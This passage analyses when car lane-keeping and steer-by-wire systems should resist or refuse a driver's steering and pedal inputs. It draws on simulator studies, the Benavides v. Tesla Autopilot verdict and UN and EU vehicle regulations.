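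A forward radar or camera would resolve part of the objection, because the car could measure the distance to the tanker and estimate whether braking is still enough. At 108 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 56 m to stop. To pass a stationary tanker 2.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide has to move 2.15 m sideways if both are centred in the lane. At a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², that takes 0.93 seconds, in which the car travels 28 m. Between 56 and 28 m from the tanker, steering can prevent a collision that braking cannot, so the system could allow the driver to steer in that range.

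At 36 km/h, the car needs about 6 m to stop but 9 m to swerve, so avoiding the tanker is no reason to enter an occupied lane. With these figures, swerving takes less distance than stopping only above about 53 km/h.

The system could also brake automatically when it refuses a lane change. At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 m in the one second a driver takes to react. Automatic braking would save that distance and leave fewer cases in which only a swerve could help.

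But a moving tanker is harder to assess than a stationary one. When it starts to brake, both vehicles are still travelling at the same speed. If the tanker slows at 6 m/s², the closing speed after half a second is only 3 m/s and the gap has shrunk by 0.75 m. A driver who saw the brake lights, or the queue beyond the tanker, may already be steering. Forward sensors may also miss a plank on the road or a child about to run out from behind a parked van.

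Even with perfect sensing, there would still be a choice between two collisions. The driver needs 2.15 m to clear the tanker, but the gap to a car alongside is only 1.7 m, so she would hit that car before she cleared the tanker. If the other vehicle is far enough behind to brake, a swerve can prevent both collisions. If it is a motorcycle beside her door, she may save herself by hitting a rider who had nothing to do with the emergency.

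### Separating the steering wheel from the tyres

In a conventional car, a shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. To refuse the driver's steering, the system has to use a motor to overpower her hands or lock the shaft. Steer-by-wire replaces this connection with electronics. A sensor measures the angle of the steering wheel, a computer calculates an angle for the tyres, and a motor at the front axle turns them. Another motor at the steering wheel recreates the feel of the road. The computer can refuse the driver's steering by ignoring the sensor, however hard she turns the wheel.

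Husam Muslim tested this kind of refusal, called decoupling, in his doctoral work, which he summarised under his family name in *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020). The 48 participants drove a Honda simulator at 80 km/h and changed lanes to pass cars travelling at 70 km/h. For half, a dangerous lane change triggered a sound and stiffened the wheel from 1 to 9.6 N·m, about the EU's limit for overriding emergency lane keeping. For the other half, the computer took over the steering and kept the car in the middle of its lane, while the driver still controlled the speed.

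Each driver met four hazards. The systems could handle two of them, which involved a vehicle in the blind spot, but not the other two. In one of those, a car that the system could not detect came up from behind at 100 km/h. In the other, a motorcycle was in the blind spot, and the car ahead suddenly stopped after the driver or the system had broken off the lane change. The driver could see the car stop but the system could not detect it, and braking alone was almost certain to fail.

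| Collisions | Stiffened wheel | Decoupled wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Within the system's limits: with the vehicle in the next lane | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Within the system's limits: with the car ahead | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Beyond the system's limits: with the vehicle in the next lane | 23 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Beyond the system's limits: with the car ahead | 9 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

Hard protection prevented every side collision that it was designed to prevent. But when a hazard was beyond the system's limits, drivers with the decoupled wheel had more than twice as many collisions with the car ahead as drivers with the stiffened wheel. Drivers with the stiffened wheel had 39 collisions in total and those with the decoupled wheel had 43, so refusing the driver's steering had no overall advantage in this test, where half of the hazards were beyond the system's limits. Such hazards are presumably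 much rarer on real roads.

This comes close to testing Inagaki's tanker example, but it puts hard protection at a greater disadvantage in two ways. The system could not sense the emergency ahead, though a real car might well be able to. It also kept control for three seconds after the danger in the next lane had passed, to warn the driver that she was about to regain control of the steering. At 80 km/h, the car travels 67 m in that time.

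Alzamili also found that drivers braked sooner with the stiffened wheel than with the decoupled one. He suggests that drivers stay attentive to other hazards when they can feel resistance but the wheel still controls the car, and that a wheel that no longer turns the car can distract them. Drivers preferred decoupling when the system could handle the hazard and the stiffened wheel when it could not.

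#### Refusing only when the driver cannot see

The second experiment tested a more selective design, which Muslim and Itoh describe in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*. Their adaptive system decouples the wheel only if the other vehicle is hidden in the blind spot. If the driver could see the vehicle through the window or in a mirror, the system stiffens the wheel instead. The reasoning is that a driver who can see the vehicle may have taken it into account, while one who can't has no basis for overruling the computer.

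Forty drivers in four groups of ten each met four hazards, all within the system's range. Unassisted drivers collided in 27 of 40 cases, compared with 10 with the stiffened wheel, 5 with the adaptive system and none with the system that always decoupled. The system that always decoupled also completed the avoidance fastest, averaging 1.16 seconds compared with 2.55 for the stiffened wheel, but drivers trusted it less than the adaptive system.

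In Muslim's experiment, soft protection reduced collisions considerably, whereas Itoh and Inagaki found it little better than a warning. The two results are compatible. Muslim's stiffened wheel came with a warning sound, and no group had the sound alone, so some or all of the benefit may have come from the sound.

The adaptive rule does not solve the tanker problem. It depends on whether the driver knows about the vehicle in the next lane, but not on whether she knows about something else, such as the tanker. If she swerved away from the tanker while a motorcycle was in her blind spot, the system would still decouple the wheel.

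#### Learning to live with refusal

Drivers need practice to work with such a system. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, followed 42 people through four weekly sessions. The participants drove first without help, then with the adaptive system after reading a short manual, then after half an hour of instruction, and finally after half an hour of practical training.

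| Crashes in 42 encounters | No system | Manual only | Instruction | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot (wheel decoupled) | 35 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fast vehicle from behind (wheel stiffened) | 21 | 16 | 7 | 0 |

The nine crashes in the second session happened even though drivers could not override the system's steering. Muslim and Itoh attribute such crashes to the driver's control of the car's speed. They counted any encounter with a time to collision below one second as a crash, so some of the nine may not have involved contact. Part of the improvement came from practice with the same hazards, and few car buyers get a month of training.

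Drivers turned the wheel further in their first session with the system than without it, by an average of 0.18 radians compared with 0.10. The largest turn was 0.99 radians, or 57 degrees. With a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1, the average of 0.18 radians would turn the tyres by about 0.7 degrees when the computer gave the steering back. If this happened instantly at 80 km/h, the car would accelerate sideways at roughly 1 to 2 m/s², enough to carry it most of the way to the lane line within about a second. Muslim and Itoh's system therefore guided the steering wheel back into line with the tyres and sounded an alarm three seconds before it returned control.

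These experiments probably make refusal look better than it would be on the road. In the second and third experiments, drivers could not see into the blind spot even by turning their heads, so they could not avoid the mistake themselves. The hazards were vehicles that were actually there, so the experiments did not test how drivers react when a system keeps them out of an empty lane. The work also comes from one university and largely from one simulator. Makoto Itoh took part in both the original comparison and the later studies, so the later results extend the original ones but do not independently replicate them.

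### Weighing the two mistakes

The choice between yielding and refusing can be stated as a comparison of expected costs. Let *p* now be the probability that the driver has a good reason that the system cannot see. Let *S* be the cost of the side collision if the system yields to a mistaken driver, and *B* the cost of blocking a driver who is right. Refusing is better only when

(1 − *p*) × *S* > *p* × *B*

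which is the same as *p* < *S* ÷ (*S* + *B*).

If blocking the driver's steering would do as much harm as the side collision, the system should refuse when *p* is below one half. If blocking would do twice as much harm, the threshold falls to one third, and if it would do ten times as much, to about 9%. The comparison must include harm to everyone involved, because a system that counted only its own driver's injuries would yield too readily when the other road user was a motorcyclist.

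*B* is an average over very different events. A driver who has seen the approaching car and judged the gap correctly loses a few seconds if the system blocks her, while one who is avoiding a tanker may lose her life. *S* should also account for mistaken lane changes that don't end in a collision. If the other driver brakes in time in half of the cases, *S* is halved. If *B* is twice the harm of a full side collision, the system should then refuse only when *p* is below one fifth.

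No one has measured *p*. It is probably very small for a smooth, signalled lane change beside a motorcycle on an otherwise quiet road. It is much larger for a sudden swerve with hard braking, since drivers seldom start an ordinary overtake that way. A single rule for all lane changes would ignore this difference.

The driver's response to resistance is also evidence of whether they have a good reason to steer. In Muslim and Itoh's second experiment, stiffening the wheel and sounding a warning cut collisions by 63%, so suppose that 37% of mistaken drivers keep steering against the resistance. Suppose also that 80% of drivers with a good reason do so. If *p* is 10% before the system resists, it rises to 19% when the driver keeps steering, and with a threshold of one third the system should still refuse. If *p* starts at 20%, it rises to 35%, and the system should yield.

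This favours resisting first and refusing only if the driver persists and the system detects no danger ahead. A slow lane change may leave enough time for that. In a quick one, automatic steering has to start around when the tyre reaches the line, so the system must decide whether to refuse before the driver has responded to any resistance.

### Who answers for a refused input

Authority and responsibility normally go together. If the system yields and the driver hits the motorcycle, she is responsible, as she would be in a car without assistance, because she chose to change lane and failed to check. If the system cancels her swerve and she hits the tanker, it is hard to see how she could be responsible, because she steered correctly and the system overrode her.

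If the car overrides the driver's steering and a crash follows, the carmaker is the obvious party to hold responsible, because its engineers decided when the car would disregard the driver. The carmaker could reply that the same rule prevents more deaths than it causes. That may be true, but the people the rule saves are difficult to identify, since a prevented side collision leaves no wreck and often no record. A driver whose swerve the car cancelled is easy to identify and might sue. A carmaker may therefore prefer a system that yields, even where refusal would do less harm overall.

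Inagaki and Sheridan argue that if there was too little time for any person to decide and act, it may be unwise to hold the driver responsible merely because she formally had all the authority. The same reasoning applies to soft protection, which lets the driver override the system by steering against its resistance. She may be unable to do so if she has only half a second to recognise an unexplained force, overcome it and complete a swerve.

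Decoupling divides responsibility further when the driver keeps control of the speed. In Alzamili's experiment, three drivers' lane changes ended in a collision with the slower car ahead even though the system was working as designed. It had steered each car back behind the slower one, and the driver was responsible for braking. She had a fair chance to do so only if she understood soon enough that the lane change was over.

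Legal work on handovers considers a system that gives control to a driver who may not be ready for it, whereas a system that refuses steering takes control from a driver who is actively using it. *Design for Driving Automation and Legal Systems* (Inagaki, 2020), for example, reports on a project that considered criminal responsibility for crashes after an automated system had asked the driver to take over. The UN rules for automated lane keeping allow a system to suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, but they apply to a car that is already driving itself.

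With steer-by-wire, crash investigators would also need separate records of the steering wheel angle and the tyre angle, because they could not tell from the tyre angle alone which way the driver was trying to go.

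## What accelerator and brake input should change

Turning the steering wheel shows which way the driver wants to go, even if she has not seen what is there, whereas pressing a pedal shows at most that she wants to go faster or slower. The driver in the motorway scene may press the accelerator because she is about to overtake the lorry, because the cruise control is leaving too large a gap, because her foot is resting on the pedal, or because she has mistaken it for the brake. Only overtaking involves leaving the lane, and the press does not show when she will steer or whether she has looked.

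How much an accelerator press reveals also depends on whether cruise control is on. When lane keeping assist runs without cruise control, the driver's foot is on the accelerator most of the time, so only a sudden change in pressure means much. With cruise control on, her foot is normally off the pedal, and a press overrides the speed control as soon as she requests more acceleration than the system is commanding.

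Hard braking suggests an alert driver, but it does not show whether she means to stop behind an obstacle or steer around it.

### What each pedal overrides

The rules depend on whether a person or the system is driving. The table compares UNECE's Regulation No 171, which covers lane centring, with its *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping.

| Driver's action | Lane centring (Regulation 171) | Automated lane keeping (Regulation 157) |
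|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed control stops until the driver takes a separate action. Steering support may continue. | Speed control yields and the car asks the driver to take over. The system deactivates only if she is holding the wheel. |
| Accelerates harder than the system | Speed control yields, then resumes. Steering support may continue. | Speed control may yield, and the car asks the driver to take over. The system deactivates only if she is holding the wheel. |
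| Steers | Steering support yields. | The system deactivates if she is holding the wheel and steers beyond a threshold. |

Under Regulation 171, speed control resumes automatically after the driver accelerates but not after she brakes, probably because resuming after braking would speed the car up again. If she has slowed from 110 to 80 km/h for a queue that the sensors have not yet detected, a system that resumed when she released the brake would accelerate towards the queue. If she has sped up from 110 to 125 km/h to pass a lorry, resuming when she releases the accelerator only slows the car back to 110.

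Regulation 157 is stricter about pedals because the system is in primary control, and the driver may have her hands in her lap and her eyes on a screen. Suppose the car is travelling at 108 km/h on a bend with a radius of 500 m, and her foot brushes the brake. If that switched off the system's steering and the front wheels straightened at once, the car would reach the lane line, 0.85 m from its side, in just under a second. The system therefore keeps steering while it prompts her to take over. If she does not respond, it can begin stopping the car, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt.

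With lane centring, the driver is supposed to be watching the road and ready to steer, so the system can respond to the pedals without first checking that her hands are on the wheel. A sudden loss of steering would still be dangerous if she had let go. Regulation 171 directly addresses this danger in one case, when the driver accelerates past the country's maximum speed limit. Lane centring may not assist above that limit, so she eventually loses the steering support too. The carmaker has to keep the change controllable, for example by having the system continue to steer while her hands are off the wheel.

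### When the driver sets the speed and the car steers

When the driver presses the accelerator, they take control of the speed, but the car may keep steering. The car has then dropped from level 2 driving automation, where it supports both steering and speed, to level 1, where it supports only one of them. The driver may not notice because the steering wheel feels the same. Regulation 171 lets the system remain in its "active" mode, so the status display need not change either.

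While a driver presses the accelerator, her input has priority over the car's speed control, which includes keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. She may mistakenly assume that the car is still keeping that distance.

She may also expect the car to follow any bend it could follow before. Regulation 171 requires lane centring to adapt its speed to bends, because a faster car needs more sideways acceleration to stay in its lane:

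sideways acceleration = speed² ÷ radius of the bend

The regulation normally requires the steering support to hold the lane only up to a lateral acceleration that the carmaker sets, at no more than 3 m/s². On a bend with a radius of 250 m, a car reaches 3 m/s² at about 99 km/h. If the driver overrides only the speed control, using the accelerator to hold 120 km/h, the bend requires 4.4 m/s² and the steering support may be unable to keep the car in the lane.

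Automatic emergency braking is the protection drivers are most likely to misjudge. It is separate from cruise control, and Regulation 171 forbids lane centring to suppress it, but that rule does not settle what happens when the driver presses the accelerator. Many systems disable emergency braking after a hard press, because their designers treat it as a sign that the driver has seen the danger. A light press may leave the braking available, and few drivers are likely to know how hard a press disables it in their own car.

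### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida crash shows how dangerous this divided control can be. The facts below come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), which separates undisputed facts from disputed ones.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, with Autopilot on. Because the road was not a highway, the cruise control limited the car to 45 mph (72 km/h). McGee used the accelerator to reach 62 mph (100 km/h), while Autopilot continued to steer. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

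Both sides accepted that Autopilot stays engaged when the driver presses the accelerator by 20%, and that McGee pressed it no further than that. After six seconds of such an override, the car displays a message that the cruise control will not brake. McGee's car showed this message about 66 seconds, and well over a kilometre, before the impact. The order records no further alert until about 1.65 seconds before the impact, when Autopilot aborted and displayed a visual warning. The car was then 46 m from the Tahoe at 62 mph. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs 48 m to stop from that speed, so even a driver who reacted instantly could not have stopped in time.

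The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. Its collision warning and emergency braking could work at speeds up to 90 mph, but neither activated. The two sides disputed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

A driver can understand his duties and still misjudge the car. McGee accepted in his testimony that it was his job to watch for stop signs and drive safely, but he said he had thought a car on Autopilot would stop for a parked vehicle.

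#### What each side made of the override

Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that McGee alone had caused the crash, because he was speeding, had taken his eyes off the road and was overriding the cruise control. The company said that no car would have stopped while its driver was commanding it to go, and that no car on sale in 2019 could brake automatically for an object off the road and outside its lane.

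According to Tesla, the plaintiffs claimed three design defects: Autopilot worked on a road it was not designed for, it monitored the driver only through his hands on the wheel, and its emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's lane. One of the plaintiffs' experts, the engineer Alan Moore, concluded that McGee was probably more distracted with Autopilot on. Judge Beth Bloom found a reasonable basis for this conclusion because, without the steering support, McGee would have had to hold the wheel more often or risk drifting out of his lane.

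The two arguments are compatible. The cruise control did not slow the car because McGee was pressing the accelerator, and the automatic steering helps explain how he could search the floor at 62 mph without leaving the road. In an ordinary car, he might have noticed the tyres running onto the unpaved shoulder. The plaintiffs' case was weakest on whether he would have behaved differently without Autopilot. Moore conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed without it, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in cars not using Autopilot.

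Better monitoring might not have saved him either. Regulation 171, which does not apply in the United States, now requires lane centring systems to warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds. A car travelling at 62 mph covers 139 m in that time. A driver who searched for his phone for four seconds could therefore hit something before the car had to warn him.

#### The verdict and the appeal

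Before the trial, Bloom rejected the argument that McGee's admissions automatically made him solely responsible. She pointed to his testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). The plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled, so he was not a defendant (Fortune, 2025).

In August 2025, the jury held McGee primarily responsible and put 33% of the blame on Tesla, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. It ordered Tesla to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

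The verdict does not establish that a car must stop steering when its driver presses the accelerator, because none of the three alleged defects was about that.

Tesla has appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's safety claims misled McGee and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was urging the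 court to set the verdict aside.

### When the car should refuse the accelerator

McGee pressed the accelerator lightly and on purpose. A driver who confuses the pedals while parking may press it to the floor, and some cars have a system designed to disregard that. UN Regulation No 175 covers these systems under the name acceleration control for pedal error. The system limits engine or motor power if the driver presses the accelerator hard while the car is stationary or slow and an obstacle is close in front.

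There is very little time for a warning. A car that starts 1.5 m from a wall and accelerates at 3 m/s² hits it after one second, at about 11 km/h. A driver needs roughly that long to react, so she would only be starting to move her foot when the car hit the wall.

Refusing full acceleration when a car is stationary and facing a wall a metre and a half away is easier to justify than refusing a lane change. A driver rarely has a good reason to accelerate fully towards a wall, but she may have several reasons to swerve towards an occupied lane. The stationary car is also usually safe where it is, while keeping a driver in her lane on a motorway may leave her heading for a braking tanker.

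Comparing the two harms, as in the previous section, gives the same answer. If hitting the wall would do ten times as much harm as holding the car back for a few seconds, the system should hold the car back unless the driver is at least 91% likely to have a good reason to accelerate. If the two harms were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

Persistence can justify yielding to a driver's steering, but persistent pressure on the accelerator can be a mistake. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will press harder when the car does not stop. If the system yielded to greater force, it would do so just when her mistake was getting worse.

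A driver may need to accelerate even when the system detects an obstacle. For example, a driver trapped on a level crossing may need to drive through the barrier, or a sensor may mistake tall grass for a wall. The system therefore needs an override that a panicking driver is unlikely to trigger by accident, such as releasing the accelerator completely and pressing it again.

Regulation 157 lets the system suppress driver input that risks an imminent collision, including accelerator input, even at much higher speeds. It defines an imminent collision as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid.

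### The accelerator as a reason to hold back a correction

Lane keeping software can instead treat a firm press of the accelerator as a reason to yield. It may suppress a correction if the press comes shortly before the car nears the line, much as abrupt acceleration cancels Mazda's lane departure warning.

The benefit of holding back after a pedal press depends on how often drifting drivers also press the pedal. The invented detector from earlier opposes ten deliberate crossings for every 0.95 drifts it corrects. If a firm new press accompanies 60% of those crossings and 10% of the drifts, holding back after such a press cuts unwanted interventions from 10 to 4 and corrected drifts from 0.95 to about 0.86. That is worthwhile unless an uncorrected drift does more than about 63 times as much harm as an unwanted intervention. If the press accompanied 40% of the drifts, the limit would fall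 to about 16 times.

McGee's crash suggests why steady pressure on the accelerator is a poor cue. He kept his foot on the pedal for more than a minute, including while he was looking for his phone. If he had been steering himself and the car had begun to drift, a lane keeping system that treated any pedal pressure as a sign of attention would have withheld the correction he needed. A sudden increase in pressure is better evidence of an overtake, but only for a few seconds. The evidence is stronger if the driver is also steering and looking at the road. At a road edge, where there is no lane to move into, the system should ignore the increase.

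When another vehicle is approaching in the next lane, pedal input should affect the system's estimate of the danger more than its estimate of what the driver wants. Suppose a motorcycle is 30 m behind and closing at 10 m/s. If neither vehicle changes speed, it draws level with the rear of the car in three seconds. If the driver accelerates at 2 m/s², the motorcycle closes only 25 m of the gap before the speeds match, leaving 5 m. If she brakes at 3 m/s² as she pulls out, it reaches her in about 2.2 seconds. Accelerating may make an otherwise dangerous lane change possible, though with little margin, while braking makes it more dangerous. A system that goes on stand-by in both cases, as Mazda's Blind Spot Assist can, does not account for this difference.

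## What the regulations require and what they leave undefined

In the European Union and other countries that use UN vehicle regulations, an authority must certify each car model before it goes on sale, a process called type approval. The regulations limit how hard most lane keeping systems may resist the driver's steering, but largely let the carmaker decide when a system should resist. The regulations also treat the same movement of the steering wheel differently depending on which system is on.

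| System | Regulation | Force needed to override it | When it may oppose the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency lane keeping | EU 2021/646, UN 178 | At most 50 N | During a correction, but the design must minimise interventions in intended manoeuvres |
| Corrective steering, which includes lane keeping assist | UN 79 | At most 50 N | During a correction |
| Emergency steering | UN 79 | At most 50 N | When it detects a risk of collision |
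| Lane centring | UN 171 | At most 50 N | Until the driver overrides it |
| Automated lane keeping | UN 157 | A force and duration that the carmaker sets | It may even cancel the driver's input if it detects that the input risks an imminent collision |

### Emergency lane keeping

A European Commission regulation requires carmakers to design emergency lane keeping so that it minimises warnings and interventions during manoeuvres the driver intends. The regulation does not define an intended manoeuvre or limit the number of unwanted interventions. Each carmaker documents its own method, stating which signals the system detects, how the software uses them to suppress a correction and, where possible, the limit values. A technical service, a testing organisation that works for the approval authority, then assesses the documents.

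In that assessment, the technical service must check that the system will not suppress a correction when the driver is drifting, but the regulation does not require a check that the system suppresses the correction when the driver intends to leave the lane. A system that recognised only the indicator as a sign of intent could therefore pass, although drivers in the Gothenburg study had not yet signalled at the start of two in five lane changes.

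The check also covers a limited range of drifts. Up to 100 km/h, the system must correct departures at lateral speeds of 0.2 to 0.5 m/s. Between 100 and 130 km/h, the upper limit falls to 0.3 m/s. The assessment of suppression uses the same test parameters, so the regulation appears to let a carmaker treat a departure at 0.4 m/s as deliberate at 110 km/h but not at 90 km/h, even though a driver who falls asleep can drift that fast at either speed.

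The rules on override are more concrete. The European Commission sets the 50 N limit for systems that turn the steering wheel. For systems that steer with the brakes, which the driver barely feels at the wheel, the regulation requires that the driver can override them by turning the wheel no more than 25 degrees. In the earlier example of steering with the brakes, about six degrees was enough.

Once the driver has overridden the system, the regulation prohibits a sudden, significant loss of steering support, but it doesn't specify how long the fade should take. A fade over 0.2 seconds might count as sudden, while one over two seconds would keep the motor pushing against the driver as the car moved another metre sideways at 0.5 m/s.

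In one place, the regulation treats steering as evidence about the driver. If the system intervenes twice within three minutes and the driver does not steer during the intervention, it must sound an alarm. From the third intervention, each alarm must last at least ten seconds longer than the one before. The system need not sound this alarm if the driver steers against the corrections, presumably because someone who is steering is awake. The same reasoning would also exempt a driver who is awake but has failed to see a motorcycle.

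### Emergency steering towards an occupied lane

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers steering equipment, including ordinary lane keeping corrections. It also covers emergency steering, in which a system detects a possible collision and steers for a limited time to avoid it or make it less severe. The definition includes cases where the driver starts to change into a lane with another vehicle in it. A system can therefore gain approval to steer against the driver who steers towards the motorcycle, even though she means to change lane.

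The regulation doesn't make this protection compulsory. The requirements apply only to cars that have emergency steering, and the carmaker has to cover only one of the listed situations, such as an obstacle in the car's own path.

Emergency steering normally may not take the car across a lane line, but if the driver has already begun to change lane, it may steer her back into the lane she came from. It must not make the car leave the road or collide with another road user. A system that steered the driver back into the braking tanker in Inagaki's example would violate this last condition. Under a footnote, however, the carmaker shows compliance with documents and supporting evidence until countries agree on a test procedure. The strength of that evidence depends on which situations the carmaker lists, and these may not include a tanker braking at the wrong moment.

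Regulation 79 also rules out hard protection for driver assistance. It requires that the driver be able to override any assistance system at any time by a deliberate action, and its introduction gives the example of avoiding an unforeseen object in the road. Alzamili's stiffened wheel (soft protection) could meet this requirement, but his decoupled wheel (hard protection) could not, because the driver would be unable to override the system. The missing steering shaft is not the obstacle, since the regulation permits steer-by-wire.

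The 50 N force limit replaced a vaguer requirement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016) quotes a draft that required carmakers to suppress "excessive intervention of steering control", with excessive torque as the example. OICA, the international association of carmakers, asked for objective thresholds instead, which let a carmaker design a motor to stay under a set force without guessing what an official will consider excessive.

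### Lane centring and automated lane keeping

Regulation 171 requires lane centring to give priority to the driver's steering for as long as she overrides the system. The system may also let her make minor corrections, such as steering around a pothole. UNECE does not define "minor" as a distance or a time. Moving half a metre to avoid a pothole probably qualifies, but it is unclear whether holding the car half a metre off centre for ten seconds to keep away from a lorry does too.

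A car can have both lane centring and emergency lane keeping, and the EU regulation allows emergency lane keeping to stay inactive while another function is steering. If the driver overrides lane centring and heads for a solid line, emergency lane keeping may then become active and resist her a second time, using its own test of her intent. Regulation 171 requires the carmaker to describe such transitions in its documentation, but does not specify how they should work.

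Automated lane keeping is different because the system is driving. Under Regulation 157, steering overrides the system if the driver's input exceeds a "reasonable threshold" designed to prevent unintentional override. UNECE requires this threshold to include a force and a duration, and to vary with the driver's attentiveness, but gives no values. The carmaker chooses the values and justifies them to the technical service.

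The driver counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead, if she is looking at the mirrors, or if her head movement is mainly directed towards driving. As with Euro NCAP's reduced sensitivity, a driver who looks straight ahead without checking her blind spot qualifies, and she may need less force to steer into that blind spot. Switching on the indicator during automated lane keeping makes the car ask the driver to take over, whereas in lane keeping assist it usually suppresses a correction.

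The introduction to Regulation 157 states that the driver can always override the system. However, the system may reduce or suppress a steering or accelerator input that risks an imminent collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay deactivation until the risk has gone. The regulation permits these exceptions but does not require them, so a carmaker may build a system that always yields.

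The 5 m/s² of braking that defines an imminent collision also gives a limit for lane changes. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 m long, are exactly level and travelling at the same speed. To avoid the other car by braking, the driver's car has to drop back 4.5 m before their sides touch. At 5 m/s², that takes

time = √(2 × 4.5 ÷ 5) = 1.34 seconds

so the collision becomes imminent when less than 1.34 seconds remain. With the 1.7 m gap from the earlier example and a lateral speed of 1 m/s, the system may refuse the driver's steering from the moment the tyre is 0.49 m short of the line. At 0.5 m/s, it may do so once the tyre is 0.18 m past the line. Automatic steering could start as late as 0.30 m and 0.64 m past the line at those speeds, so the permission comes about 0.8 to 0.9 seconds before the last moment to act.

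Refusing the driver's steering input is easier to defend in automated lane keeping than in ordinary driver assistance. An automated lane keeping system must avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another, and it must detect objects at least 46 m ahead if its top speed is 60 km/h and 150 m ahead if it is 130 km/h. If it cancels the driver's swerve, it is still responsible for responding to the tanker. If a lane keeping assist system cancelled the swerve, the driver would have to respond to the tanker just after the system had disabled their steering.

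### Where the rules apply and how they are changing

The new UN regulation on emergency lane keeping, Regulation 178, carries over the EU's rules. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 107/00* (2025), a consultation draft, attaches the UN text as an appendix. Countries that adopt the text this way also adopt its undefined term "intended manoeuvre", and each carmaker's own definition can apply there too.

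The United States and China have not joined the 1958 agreement under which countries apply these UN regulations and recognise each other's approvals. American carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, none of which requires lane keeping or limits the force needed to override it. NHTSA tests some lane keeping and blind spot functions for its consumer ratings, but a poor rating does not keep a car off the market. China sets its own national standards. A carmaker may still use one steering design worldwide, in which case its American cars also meet the 50 N limit, though no US law requires it.

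Australia has proposed changes to Regulation 178 that would extend it to roads without lane markings. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R178* describes a debate over the plan in January 2026. Germany's representative said that Euro NCAP would introduce similar requirements, which five to seven laboratories could test at road edges they knew well, but that a regulation has to cover every kind of road edge. OICA thought the Euro NCAP test was too unfinished to copy, and Japan's representative preferred to wait for research. Covering every case would be even harder for the driver's intention, because a laboratory can't measure it as it can a road edge.

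Australia's later drafts make smaller changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they update the lane markings that the system must recognise and require the owner's instructions to list the situations in which the system deactivates itself. The list would help drivers who don't know why the system sometimes doesn't intervene. The summaries of the 2026 proposals mention no change to how a system should recognise an intended manoeuvre.

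GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) describes another proposed amendment, which would ensure that cars with certain continuous steering functions meet Regulation 171. The same source reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted an amendment to Regulation 79 in March 2026 that allows the approval of automated vehicles without manual controls, in which no one can override the system by steering.

The biggest change is a separate regulation for automated driving, which the forum adopted on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation's central requirement as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The United Nations (2026) received the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July 2026. Countries have six months from the formal notification to object,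 so the regulation can't take effect before late January 2027. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the United States and China were among those that endorsed it. Endorsement does not make it national law. The UN working party had also drafted a parallel global technical regulation, which countries outside the 1958 agreement can build into their own rules.

A safety case suits a system that drives by itself, because the carmaker's argument can cover everything the car does. It is less suited to lane keeping assist, because part of the outcome depends on how a surprised driver reacts when the steering wheel resists.

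### What the 50 N limit leaves open

The 50 N limit is a maximum, so a system that yields to light pressure from one finger also complies. The limit also doesn't specify how long the driver must push before the system yields. At a lateral speed of 0.7 m/s, the difference between a tenth of a second and a full second is 0.63 m of sideways movement. Most importantly, the limit is the same whether the next lane is empty or has a motorcycle in it. It caps how hard the driver has to push to override the system, but doesn't define when the system should resist.

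Regulation 171 is unusually frank about how firmly a regulation can demand something. Its introduction distinguishes three grades of duty:

| Wording | What it means | Example for steering |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall" | The system must always meet the requirement, including in tests | Overriding takes no more than 50 N |
| "Shall aim to" | The system should generally meet it, but circumstances may prevent this | Avoid a collision whose risk the system has detected, or reduce its severity |
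| "Shall be designed to" | Tests of performance can't easily verify it, so the authority examines the design | Keep the system's actions controllable for the driver |

The EU's requirement to minimise unwanted interventions takes the third form, although the Commission wrote it three years before Regulation 171 appeared. An official can read the logic for suppressing interventions and find it reasonable, but nobody measures how often the finished car opposes a driver who meant to cross the lane marking.

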